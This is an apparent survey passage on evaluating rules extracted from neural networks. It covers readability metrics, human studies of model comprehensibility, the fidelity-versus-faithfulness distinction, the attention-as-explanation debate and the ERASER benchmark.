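Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*, divide readability much as Towell and Shavlik did, into a "macrolevel" for the whole rule set and a "microlevel" for each rule. They consider the macrolevel largely solved, because any tree or table can be converted into a list with the same number of rules, and the shorter list is preferable. They regard the microlevel as a major open problem, because the notations in use cannot all be converted to a common form.

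Sabbatini and Calegari's simplest example has two rules, "output is A if colour is blue" and "output is A if colour is red". A single rule can replace them, with the condition written either as "colour is blue or colour is red" or as "colour is in {blue, red}". Both versions take about the same effort to apply, but the first mentions the variable twice and the second mentions it once. They conclude that counting variables and constants measures how concise a rule is rather than how readable it is.

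Sabbatini and Calegari have the same difficulty ranking m-of-n rules. They think a 1-of-5 rule is easier to understand than a 3-of-5 or a 1-of-10 rule, but they see no clear way to rank 5-of-9 against 4-of-10. They also expect readers to struggle with rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, which is the form MofN leaves rules in when it cannot simplify them. They did not test these opinions on readers.

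The order of the rules can also make them harder to read than a count suggests. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader must keep their conditions in mind as well. Sabbatini and Calegari show this with a tree that imitates a model of the Istanbul stock exchange's returns. Written as six self-contained rules, the tree has 16 conditions, some of which repeat or imply others. Removing the redundant conditions leaves 13. An ordered list makes the same predictions with only 6, so it would score best on a count of antecedents, but Sabbatini and Calegari want a readability metric to favour versions like the one with 13 over both of the others.

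Their results on the same data also show what can happen when comprehensibility is judged by the number of rules. The model was a linear regression, which predicts the return from a weighted sum of other market indices. A method called GridREx described it with one rule and an R² of 1.00, a perfect match to two decimal places. The six-rule tree reached only 0.78. But GridREx's rule gives its answer as a linear formula, so it probably just restates the regression it was meant to explain. That is a good outcome if the regression was already readable, but then there was no need to extract a rule from it.

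Sabbatini and Calegari also ask for a measure of coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies (the completeness score from the first section). They suggest calculating it on the data or on inputs sampled from the whole range of possible values. Trees cover every input by construction, but lists may not, and GridREx's single rule left some test cases without a prediction. Coverage matters alongside size because a method can always shorten a list by deleting rules. If fidelity is then calculated only where a rule still applies, the shorter list may even appear to match the network better.

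Rules can also overlap, meaning that more than one applies to the same input. If they give different answers, the reader needs to know which one takes precedence, and a count of rules and antecedents does not reflect this. Sabbatini and Calegari think overlap can usually be ignored in practice, because most extraction methods either produce rules that do not overlap or give each rule a confidence that resolves conflicts. When rules have confidences, however, the reader still has to compare them.

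They eventually want a single score that a program could use to tune extraction methods automatically. They propose multiplying measures of predictive performance, readability and coverage, with weights that users can adjust, but they do not yet have a formula for readability. Multiplying has the advantage that a rule set with almost no coverage cannot make up for it by being short. But it hides the trade-off that Craven's curves show, since a large gain in readability could conceal a loss of fidelity that matters to the user.

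As a starting point for the readability part, Sabbatini and Calegari suggest letting users rank the notations. Users might, for example, prefer plain conditions to m-of-n rules and m-of-n rules to weighted sums. Such a ranking would show which notations users prefer, but not whether they make fewer mistakes with them.

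## Did anyone test whether people understood the rules, and what did they find?

In the 1990s, rule-extraction researchers seldom tested whether people understood the rules. In a few medical studies, doctors gave their opinions of learned models, but those models came directly from patient records, not from a network. Most controlled experiments on trees, rules and other simple models came after 2010. They give some support to judging comprehensibility by size, since people take longer over more complex models. They also showed that format and familiar names matter, that people do not reliably prefer shorter rules, and that people who can predict a model's output may still overlook its mistakes.

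### Psychology in place of readers

In the abstract of their 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik list "human comprehensible" rules among the four major results of their empirical tests. Their evidence was the counts described earlier and their own reading of the rules. To link the counts to human comprehension, they cited three works of psychology.

Towell and Shavlik cited George Miller's 1956 essay on the "magical number seven" when they called the rules of both MofN and SUBSET well within human limits. Miller argued that people can hold only about seven items in immediate memory, and can reliably sort simple stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, into only about seven categories. Towell and Shavlik cited *A Study of Thinking* (1956) for the claim that a rule with many antecedents is hard to understand. In that book, Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin had people work out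 a hidden rule from examples. Towell and Shavlik also cited a 1962 study of concept learning by Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene for the claim that negated antecedents make rules harder to understand.

People in these studies remembered items, told stimuli apart or discovered a concept. Someone reading an extracted rule has it on paper and doesn't need to memorise its conditions, so a limit of seven may be too strict. However, memory span doesn't measure how well people handle weighted conditions, which MofN's rules often contain.

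Some of MofN's rules are long even by Miller's standard. Of the nine promoter rules that Towell and Shavlik printed, one has 13 conditions and another has 14, and both rules divide their conditions into three groups with different weights. The average number of antecedents per rule can be within Miller's limit even when some rules far exceed it.

A direct test would have been possible. One of the shorter printed rules applies when

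3.0 × (matches in a group of four) + 1.8 × (matches in a group of two) > 10

The sum is 10.8 with three matches in the first group and one in the second, so the rule applies, but 9.6 with two matches in each, so it doesn't. Towell and Shavlik could have given biologists a rule and several DNA sequences, asked whether the rule applied to each, and recorded their mistakes and how long they took. Asking the same questions about SUBSET's rules would have tested the claim that MofN's rule sets are easier to understand as a whole.

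Towell and Shavlik admit that they were "not completely satisfied" with the comprehensibility of MofN's rules. They hoped that presenting the rules differently, improving MofN or training the networks another way would help.

### Doctors' opinions of learned models

In *Inductive and Bayesian Learning in Medical Diagnosis* (1993), Igor Kononenko compared a decision tree with a naive Bayesian classifier on four medical problems. A naive Bayesian classifier treats each feature of a patient as separate evidence for or against a diagnosis. Physicians judged its explanations to be better than the tree's, which Kononenko found surprising.

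The Bayesian explanation is a sum with one term for each feature:

contribution of a feature = log₂(probability of the disease given the feature / probability of the disease overall)

Suppose that 10% of all patients have a disease, but 20% of those with a certain symptom do. The symptom then contributes log₂(0.2 / 0.1) = 1 bit of evidence for the disease. A symptom that halved the probability would contribute one bit against it. The explanation lists every known feature of the patient, whereas a path through a tree mentions only the few that the tree tests, so the tree usually gives the shorter explanation. The physicians' preference for the longer one is therefore early evidence against judging comprehensibility by size alone. However, nobody checked whether they could use one explanation more accurately than the other.

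In his later retrospective *Machine learning for medical diagnosis*, Kononenko recalls that the transparency of this kind of classifier became an issue only in the early 1990s, although he and his colleagues had been using it since the 1980s.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) describe their study with doctors more fully in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*. They wanted rules that could detect early dementia from a patient's age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory tests. Clinicians normally add up the errors on a test and compare the total with a threshold. A program called FOCL learned more complicated rules from patient records, and some made little sense to neurologists. For example, one rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

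Pazzani and colleagues suggested two causes. Such a condition may reflect a coincidence in the data, especially near the end of a rule, where few examples remain. Or several conditions may fit the data about equally well, and the program happens to pick one an expert would find perverse. In earlier work on different data, Patrick Murphy and Pazzani had found more than 25,000 decision trees that all fitted the same 20 training examples.

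The researchers therefore added monotonicity constraints, which prevented FOCL from treating a wrong answer as a sign of health or a right answer as a sign of impairment. Accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints, 90.6% without them and 88.1% when all of them were reversed. Unconstrained rule lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 violated the constraints, while constrained lists averaged 4.30 conditions and had no violations.

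Pazzani and colleagues generated 16 lists of each kind and showed them to two neurologists in random order. The neurologists rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with number of violations | 0.433 | 0.623 |
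| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

The paper prints the correlations without signs, but the ratings imply that more violations were associated with less willingness. Both neurologists clearly preferred the constrained lists, and both differences were statistically significant. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and did not know its purpose, so those ratings are more persuasive.

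Pazzani and colleagues conclude that size influenced one neurologist, though less than the violations did. Even that is doubtful, because every correlation with size is below about 0.35, and values that low could easily be due to chance if each correlation covers all 32 lists. The study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of size, because FOCL had already shortened all the lists. Neurologists might not care whether a list has four conditions or six but still reject a list of fifty.

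The ratings also measure willingness to use a rule, which is different from understanding it. A neurologist could reject "does not know the date, therefore normal" because they understood it. The second neurologist gave even the constrained lists an average of only 2.38 out of 10, so removing the violations made the rules less objectionable but still not acceptable.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) extended the work to a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use rules learned with the constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others. In both papers, the rules came from a program that learned directly from data, so the results do not show how doctors would react to a rule extracted from a neural network if its condition seemed strange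 but correctly described the network.

Pazzani later found a similar preference with linear formulas. Ordinary regression can give a feature a negative weight even though experts expect it to have a positive effect. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, about a project with the psychologist Dorrit Billman that began in 1998, Pazzani reports that people noticed these unexpected signs and were more willing to use formulas from a version of regression that ruled them out. That version was about as accurate as ordinary regression. He also says experts want models that stay stable when the data change slightly, which is close to what rule-extraction researchers meant by consistency.

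In the early 1990s, Jaap Suermondt and Gregory Cooper tested whether explanations helped people make medical diagnoses. Their paper, *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, studied belief networks, which connect diseases and symptoms through probabilities and are not neural networks. Participants who received explanations of how the network had reached its conclusions made more accurate diagnoses than a control group, were more confident in them and found the results clearer. They were also more critical of the network, so the explanations evidently did more than win their approval. A similar experiment on extracted rules could have shown whether reading them helped people make better decisions.

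### Why were such tests rare?

One reason is that researchers found comprehensibility hard to measure, as Craven, Towell and Shavlik all admitted. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that this difficulty influenced the whole field. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to judge machine learning by both predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. Accuracy was easy to measure, and definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to mention only accuracy.

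In 2000 Pazzani pointed out that researchers did not agree on whether rules, trees or other representations were the easiest to understand, and that no psychological study seemed to have compared them.

Other explanations are plausible but less well documented. Most extraction papers used public data sets, so no hospital or laboratory was waiting to use the results. Researchers also had no standard task for testing readers' understanding, although they had a standard way to calculate accuracy. Experts' time is expensive, and a researcher who compares several methods on several data sets may need a separate group of experts for each. But cost alone cannot explain why there were almost no tests, since Pazzani and colleagues needed only two neurologists and 32 sheets of paper.

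In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik argue that rule extraction had had less influence than it should, and that it could have much more if researchers turned to "several commonly overlooked issues". Later researchers mostly cite the paper for adding two criteria to fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility. These are scalability, or how well a method copes with large problems, and generality, or how few restrictions it places on the network, and both can be judged without asking anyone to read the rules.

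### Can people apply a model correctly?

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) made the missing comparison in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. They asked business students with no training in such models to solve a series of problems about credit decisions using decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, "oblique" rules and decision tables. Oblique rules have the same weighted form as the rules that MofN could not simplify. A decision table is a grid of the possible combinations of conditions, with the resulting class for each.

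Huysmans and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct, how long it took and how confident the student was. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and the students also voted them the easiest to use. Rule-extraction researchers had mostly chosen between rules and trees, and their counts of size did not predict this result. A table usually contains more cells than the equivalent tree has nodes, but readers can find the right column without following a chain of tests. However, the experiment used small problems, and a full table doubles in size with each added yes/no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 combinations.

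Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity cause difficulty in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Their participants, recruited online, read sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of fictional aliens. The fictional setting prevented participants from relying on what they already knew, which had been so important to Pazzani's neurologists. Participants had three tasks:

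- work out what the rules would recommend for a given case;
- check whether a proposed recommendation followed from the rules;
- decide whether the recommendation would change if one fact about the case changed.

Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rule sets, how often terms were repeated and the number of new concepts, which were terms that the rules defined in one place and used in another. Greater complexity generally slowed people down, and new concepts slowed them the most. Complexity had much less effect on the accuracy of their answers. Participants found the questions about a changed fact particularly hard, as the earlier example of a 5-of-10 test would suggest.

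The result on new concepts is relevant to MofN's promoter rules, which first test whether the sites at minus 10 and minus 35 are present and then combine the two results. This structure makes the rules smaller when measured by a count, because the later rule can refer to each site by name. Readers who don't know the names have to keep looking up the definitions, as Lage and colleagues' participants did. Biologists already know what the sites are, so they should find the rules easier to follow.

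Muggleton and colleagues tested the effect of names more directly. They used programs that learn logical rules, such as rules defining family relationships. These programs sometimes create intermediate concepts but cannot give them meaningful names. The researchers defined comprehensibility as how accurately people could apply a set of rules to new cases after studying it briefly. They found that it depended on the complexity of the rules and whether they contained unnamed concepts. This result, based on people's performance and not only their opinions, supports Freitas's view that size alone is not enough to judge comprehensibility.

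### Michie's criterion

Muggleton and colleagues also wanted to test a standard that Michie had proposed in 1988. Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning:

- Weak: the system makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- Strong: it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read.
- Ultra-strong: it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

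Rule-extraction researchers generally aimed for the second level, since they turned a network into readable symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people. It is difficult to meet because people must be able to follow a rule that they would not have discovered for themselves from the same examples.

Participants in the experiment could not learn a relational concept (one that depends on how several things are connected) from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that a program called Metagol had learned. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. The program had therefore met Michie's criterion for the concept tested. The result does not extend to every concept, since others may be easy to discover without help or too complicated to use even when stated.

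A follow-up showed that readable rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people to play simple two-person games. Learned rules helped when they were simple enough to follow and saved the player mental work. When the rules did not meet these conditions, people who received them did significantly worse than those who learned without help. Rules that scored well on fidelity and accuracy could therefore still harm their readers' performance.

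Neither experiment involved a neural network, but the measure that Muggleton and colleagues used could be combined with fidelity. Someone who reads extracted rules to find out what a network will do can go wrong in two ways: by misapplying the rules, or by applying them correctly where they disagree with the network. For a task with two classes, let q be the share of cases in which the reader applies the rules correctly and F the fidelity. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reader predicts the network's answer correctly on a share

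qF + (1 − q)(1 − F)

of the cases. The second term covers the cases in which the two errors cancel out. Suppose that a long rule set has 95% fidelity but readers apply it correctly only 80% of the time, while a short one has 88% fidelity and readers apply it correctly 97% of the time. Readers of the long rules would predict the network correctly in 77% of cases, and readers of the short rules in about 86%. The rules with lower fidelity would give people a better idea of what the network does. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why neither fidelity nor a count can settle which rule set is more useful to a reader.

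### Do people prefer shorter rules?

In *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people which of several models they found more understandable. Respondents generally favoured decision trees over lists of rules. The survey measured only how understandable the models seemed, and people may misjudge how well they could use them, although in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues people did best with the format they preferred.

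In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) questioned the usual preference for short rules. They showed online workers pairs of rules that made the same prediction and asked which was more plausible, meaning which they would sooner accept as an explanation. The rules were about road accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Across about 3,000 judgments, the workers showed no strong preference for the shorter rule, and on some subjects they slightly preferred the longer one.

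They relate this result to errors of judgment, the most familiar of which is the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Extra conditions can similarly make a rule more convincing without making it more reliable.

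Kononenko's physicians fit the same pattern, since they preferred an explanation that listed all the evidence. They may have had better reasons than the online workers, because a diagnosis often depends on many findings. The preference is still a poor guide to how long a rule should be. People needed more time for longer rules in Lage and colleagues' experiment, so a rule set that people find more convincing may be harder for them to use.

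### Can people notice a model's mistakes?

An auditor may read a model to find out when not to trust it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether simplicity helps with this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear formula. The formula used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. All the versions made essentially the same predictions, so the model's accuracy could not explain differences in participants' behaviour.

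People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output for a new apartment, so the formula succeeded by the usual standard of comprehensibility. But when its output was good, these people did not follow it more closely than others did.

The formula made large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. More troublingly, participants who could see the weights were *less* able to notice and correct these errors than participants who saw only the predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights overloaded participants with information and drew their attention away from the apartment's odd features.

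This seems to contradict Suermondt and Cooper, whose explanations made people more critical of a belief network and more accurate in their diagnoses. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Suermondt and Cooper explained how the network had reached its conclusions, whereas participants in the apartment study saw the formula with its weights and had to interpret it themselves. Being more critical of a model in general is also different from noticing a particular error. The two results suggest that the benefit depends on what people see and what they have to do with it, so we can't safely infer one kind of success from another.

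A reader who noticed that an extracted rule gave an absurd answer would also have to work out whether the error came from the network or from the extraction. TREPAN's first promoter trees repeated only about 40% of their networks' mistakes, so a reader who caught every mistake in such a tree would still miss most of the network's.

### How many papers test people now?

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers that used terms related to explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 also used terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. They examined those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, included some kind of study with people.

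That figure is probably too low, because a keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words. If 1% of the roughly 18,000 papers removed at the second step contained a study with people, the number of studies would rise from 128 to about 308 and the share to 1.7%. The original total may also include papers that only use an existing explanation method, which have less need for a new study with people.

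Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) found a much higher figure in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. About one in five had evaluated the method with users, while one in three offered only examples chosen to look convincing. The review covered far fewer papers than the other count, and they came from leading conferences, where peer reviewers may be more likely to demand user tests. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 30, so neither is a reliable estimate for the whole field, but in both counts most researchers who proposed or discussed explanations for people had not tested them with users.

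## Is fidelity the same as faithfulness, and comprehensibility the same as plausibility?

Fidelity is different from faithfulness, and comprehensibility is different from plausibility, although researchers have often used the terms interchangeably. Rules with high fidelity give the same answers as the network, but they can reach those answers for different reasons, in which case they are not faithful to it. A reader can also understand a rule without finding it plausible. Confusing the terms does most harm when rules score well on fidelity and read convincingly, since they may still misdescribe how the network works.

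### The four terms compared

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They write about models that process language, but the definitions also fit extracted rules.

| Term | Question | Suitable evidence |
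|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the rules give the network's answers? | Both sets of answers to the same inputs |
| Faithfulness | Do the rules give the network's reasons? | Effects of changing the inputs or the network's parts |
| Comprehensibility | Can a reader understand and use the rules? | Readers' speed and mistakes on set tasks |
| Plausibility | Does the reader find the rules convincing? | Readers' ratings, or a match with experts' reasons |

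Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers tend to link fidelity to faithfulness through an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Identical reasoning does produce identical predictions, so rules that disagree with the network on some input cannot be completely faithful to it. But different reasoning can also produce identical predictions, so even a perfect fidelity score does not establish faithfulness.

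Comprehensibility and plausibility differ in a similar way. Neurologists could understand the dementia rule about not knowing the date and still not accept it. A rule can also convince people who could not apply it correctly.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns against ranking explanations by people's reactions alone. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit the user. People trust models that fit their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, users can rate an explanation highly because it repeats their mistake. Publication could make this worse, because researchers imitate the methods that score best. Herman offers no experiment measuring the size of the effect, but the mechanism is believable. If a network had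 learned the strange rule about dates, neurologists' ratings would have favoured an explanation that left it out.

By Herman's definition, even shortening a rule set counts as persuasion, since it gives up fidelity to help the reader. Herman suggests first fitting a tree as closely as possible, perhaps to a depth of 40, and then cutting it to a depth of 10 as a separate step. Craven's curves of fidelity against tree size give much the same information. However, Herman treats "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms, so measuring the first step would still show only how well the tree's answers match the network's.

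Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that people's judgments of an explanation should not be used to measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This is about right for a network with 3,000 links but too strong for small networks, since anyone can check the three rules for the five-input network by hand.

They also object to using people's performance as evidence of faithfulness. Their example is an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when they see punctuation highlighted, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. The more accurate diagnoses in Suermondt and Cooper's experiment therefore show that the explanations were useful,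 but not that they were faithful.

### Perfect fidelity for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner for exactly those patients who are too ill to move. A network predicts which patients are at high risk from records that contain both facts, but its answer depends only on whether the scanner was portable. An extraction method produces the rule "if too ill to move, then high risk". The test set contains 200 patients:

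| Portable scanner | Too ill to move | Network | Rule | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High risk | High risk | 80 |
| No | No | Low risk | Low risk | 120 |
| Yes | No | High risk | Low risk | 0 |
| No | Yes | Low risk | High risk | 0 |

The rule has 100% fidelity and one antecedent. Any doctor can understand it and most would find it plausible, but it gives the wrong reason for every one of the network's answers.

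A researcher can expose it by changing only the scanner entry in each record and running the network again. The network's answer changes for all 200 patients while the rule's answers stay the same, so agreement drops from 100% to zero.

TREPAN's artificial inputs would also reveal the problem. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so 40% of its invented patients would have the portable scanner and, independently, 40% would be too ill to move. The rule would agree with the network on only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them. Drawing features separately was a weakness when it produced pregnant men, but here it helps by producing patients with one feature and not the other, which never occurs among real patients. A tree learner with only the 200 labelled records would have no basis for choosing between the features.

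The test assumes that the network's answers to unnatural records show how it handles natural ones. It can also miss a feature the network uses if another feature is enough to produce the same answer. A second network, for example, might predict high risk if *either* entry is "yes". For a patient with both, changing one entry at a time has no effect, which would suggest that neither matters. The researcher has to change both together, and the number of combinations to try doubles with every added feature.

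Even a complete set of such tests shows only how the answer depends on the inputs. "x1 and (x2 or x3)" always gives the same answer as "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)", but a network could calculate that answer in either way. The full rule lists from NN2Rules would pass every such test, at least for ReLU networks, but they might not follow the network's internal steps. The lists would be enough for an auditor who wants to know which facts about a patient affect the answer, but a researcher who wants to know what the hidden units do would need more.

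The wrong reason is harmless to someone who only needs to predict the network's answers, as long as the two features keep occurring together. If the hospital began using the portable scanner for everyone, the network would label every patient high risk, and a reader of the rule would not have expected this.

### When rules match what experts believe

Towell and Shavlik judged individual promoter rules partly by comparing them with the biological literature. They reported that the rules generally confirmed the importance of the DNA bases named there, while allowing a less than perfect match. This was partly a plausibility check, because it compared the rules with experts' reasons.

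MofN has a better claim to faithfulness than a method that uses only the network's answers, because it takes its rules from the weights. But it first averages and deletes some of those weights, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that only copying each unit and its links would limit how the rules can differ from the network. The rules' agreement with biology does not show how much these changes mattered, and some agreement was to be expected because the network started out as a copy of the biologists' rules.

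Valuing the agreement is still reasonable. With only 106 examples, many patterns could separate promoters from other DNA by coincidence. Biologists identified the two binding sites from other evidence, so a rule that uses those sites is more likely to work on new sequences. Pazzani's experiments with dementia screening also support this, since removing the conditions that experts found perverse did not reduce accuracy.

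The opposing view is that a familiar rule can hide what the network learned. Towell and Shavlik's data show how this could happen. They took all 53 non-promoters, each 57 bases long, at random from one viral fragment of about 1,500 bases. The sequences total 3,021 bases, so many must overlap. A network could therefore have done well partly by learning to recognise that fragment. Cross-validation would not have exposed this, because the non-promoters in the test sets came from it too. There is no evidence that the network did this, but a biologist who checked the rules for known binding sites would have been unlikely to notice if it had.

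Towell and Shavlik treated agreement with biologists as support for the rules, but when the rules lacked the conformation requirement, they took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis. Each inference may be right, but a comparison that the rules cannot fail does not test their faithfulness to the network. EITHER and LINUS also made little or no use of the requirement, but their results concern the DNA data, not the network. One could test the network by changing bases outside the two binding sites and seeing whether its output changes.

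Which view is right depends on what the reader wants to know. Agreement with experts is useful evidence about whether a rule is true of DNA, but poor evidence about what a particular network learned, especially where the network is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring faithfulness with reasons supplied by people, because a method should explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Agreement also depends on whom the researcher asks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that when a network recognises bullmastiffs, people who know little about dogs may prefer an explanation that highlights features common to all dogs.

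### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 a similar disagreement arose over networks that classify text. Many of them contain an attention mechanism. The network turns each of T words into a vector h, gives each vector a weight α, and passes the weighted average to its output layer:

average = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Researchers often displayed them as a heat map over the text, which encouraged readers to treat the brightest words as the reasons for the answer.

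Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. They mainly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information about all the other words. Their ten data sets included film reviews, news articles and hospital records.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sharply the output responds to a small change in the word's input (its gradient), and how much the output changes if the word is left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and class. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. τ was probably lower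 in the recurrent network because its attention weights apply to vectors that each reflect more than one word.

Next they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for that output. They found very different alternatives for many texts, but seldom for records of patients with diabetes, where a few highly indicative words probably determine the output.

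Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the altered attention weights. A trained network calculates these weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had set theirs separately for each text, so no network had produced them. The film reviews in the data also average 179 words, and with that many weights contributing to a single output, different combinations can be expected to give the same result.

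Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

- They gave every word the same weight. On two news data sets this hardly affected performance, so they dropped those data sets as uninformative about attention.
- They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. For patients without diabetes it already varied widely.
- They trained a second network, the "adversary", to copy the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible.
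- They used attention weights from both networks to guide a simple model that sees each word in isolation.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right.

| Data set | Original network | Equal weights | Simple model, original attention | Simple model, adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
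| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The adversaries could closely match the original predictions on all four data sets while using clearly different attention. In most cases, however, large departures from the original attention changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's altered weights had suggested. The simple model also usually performed poorly when it used the adversary's attention. The diabetes result is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the adversary itself scored only 0.690. The clearest case is film reviews, where the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, but the simple model's score fell to 0.700 with the adversary's attention.

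Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to the answer. But a different model's success with the attention weights shows that the weights pick out words useful for the *task*, which is closer to accuracy than to faithfulness.

The adversaries don't prove that attention is unfaithful either. If one network used the scanner entry and another used the illness entry, they would give the same answers for every real patient, but faithful explanations of them would have to differ. Likewise, two text classifiers with the same predictions and different attention might reach those predictions in different ways.

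Much of the remaining dispute is over what counts as an "explanation". Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for an output, so a very different alternative explanation is a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. If an explanation need only be plausible, alternatives don't count against it, and researchers should ask people whether they find it plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful account cautious.

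In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested attention as an explanation with human participants, using only tasks where it matched other importance measures well. They still found it unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word importances should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. This is a good question, though those methods need testing too.

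### ERASER's two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put plausibility and faithfulness into one benchmark and scored them separately. It has seven data sets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. A method's match with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, let m(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to the full text x, and r the words that the explanation selects:

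comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If r contains the words the model relied on, deleting them should reduce its confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. (The name is unrelated to comprehensibility.) Keeping only those words should preserve its confidence, so low sufficiency is good. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

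Sufficiency is similar to the claim in an extracted rule that certain conditions are enough for an answer. But a proof by Thrun's method covers every possible value of the other inputs, while ERASER only tests what happens when they are deleted.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of an input, and with random scores. Three of the data sets show the range of results:

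| Data set | Method | Match with people's choices | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Common-sense questions | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
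| Sentence pairs | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

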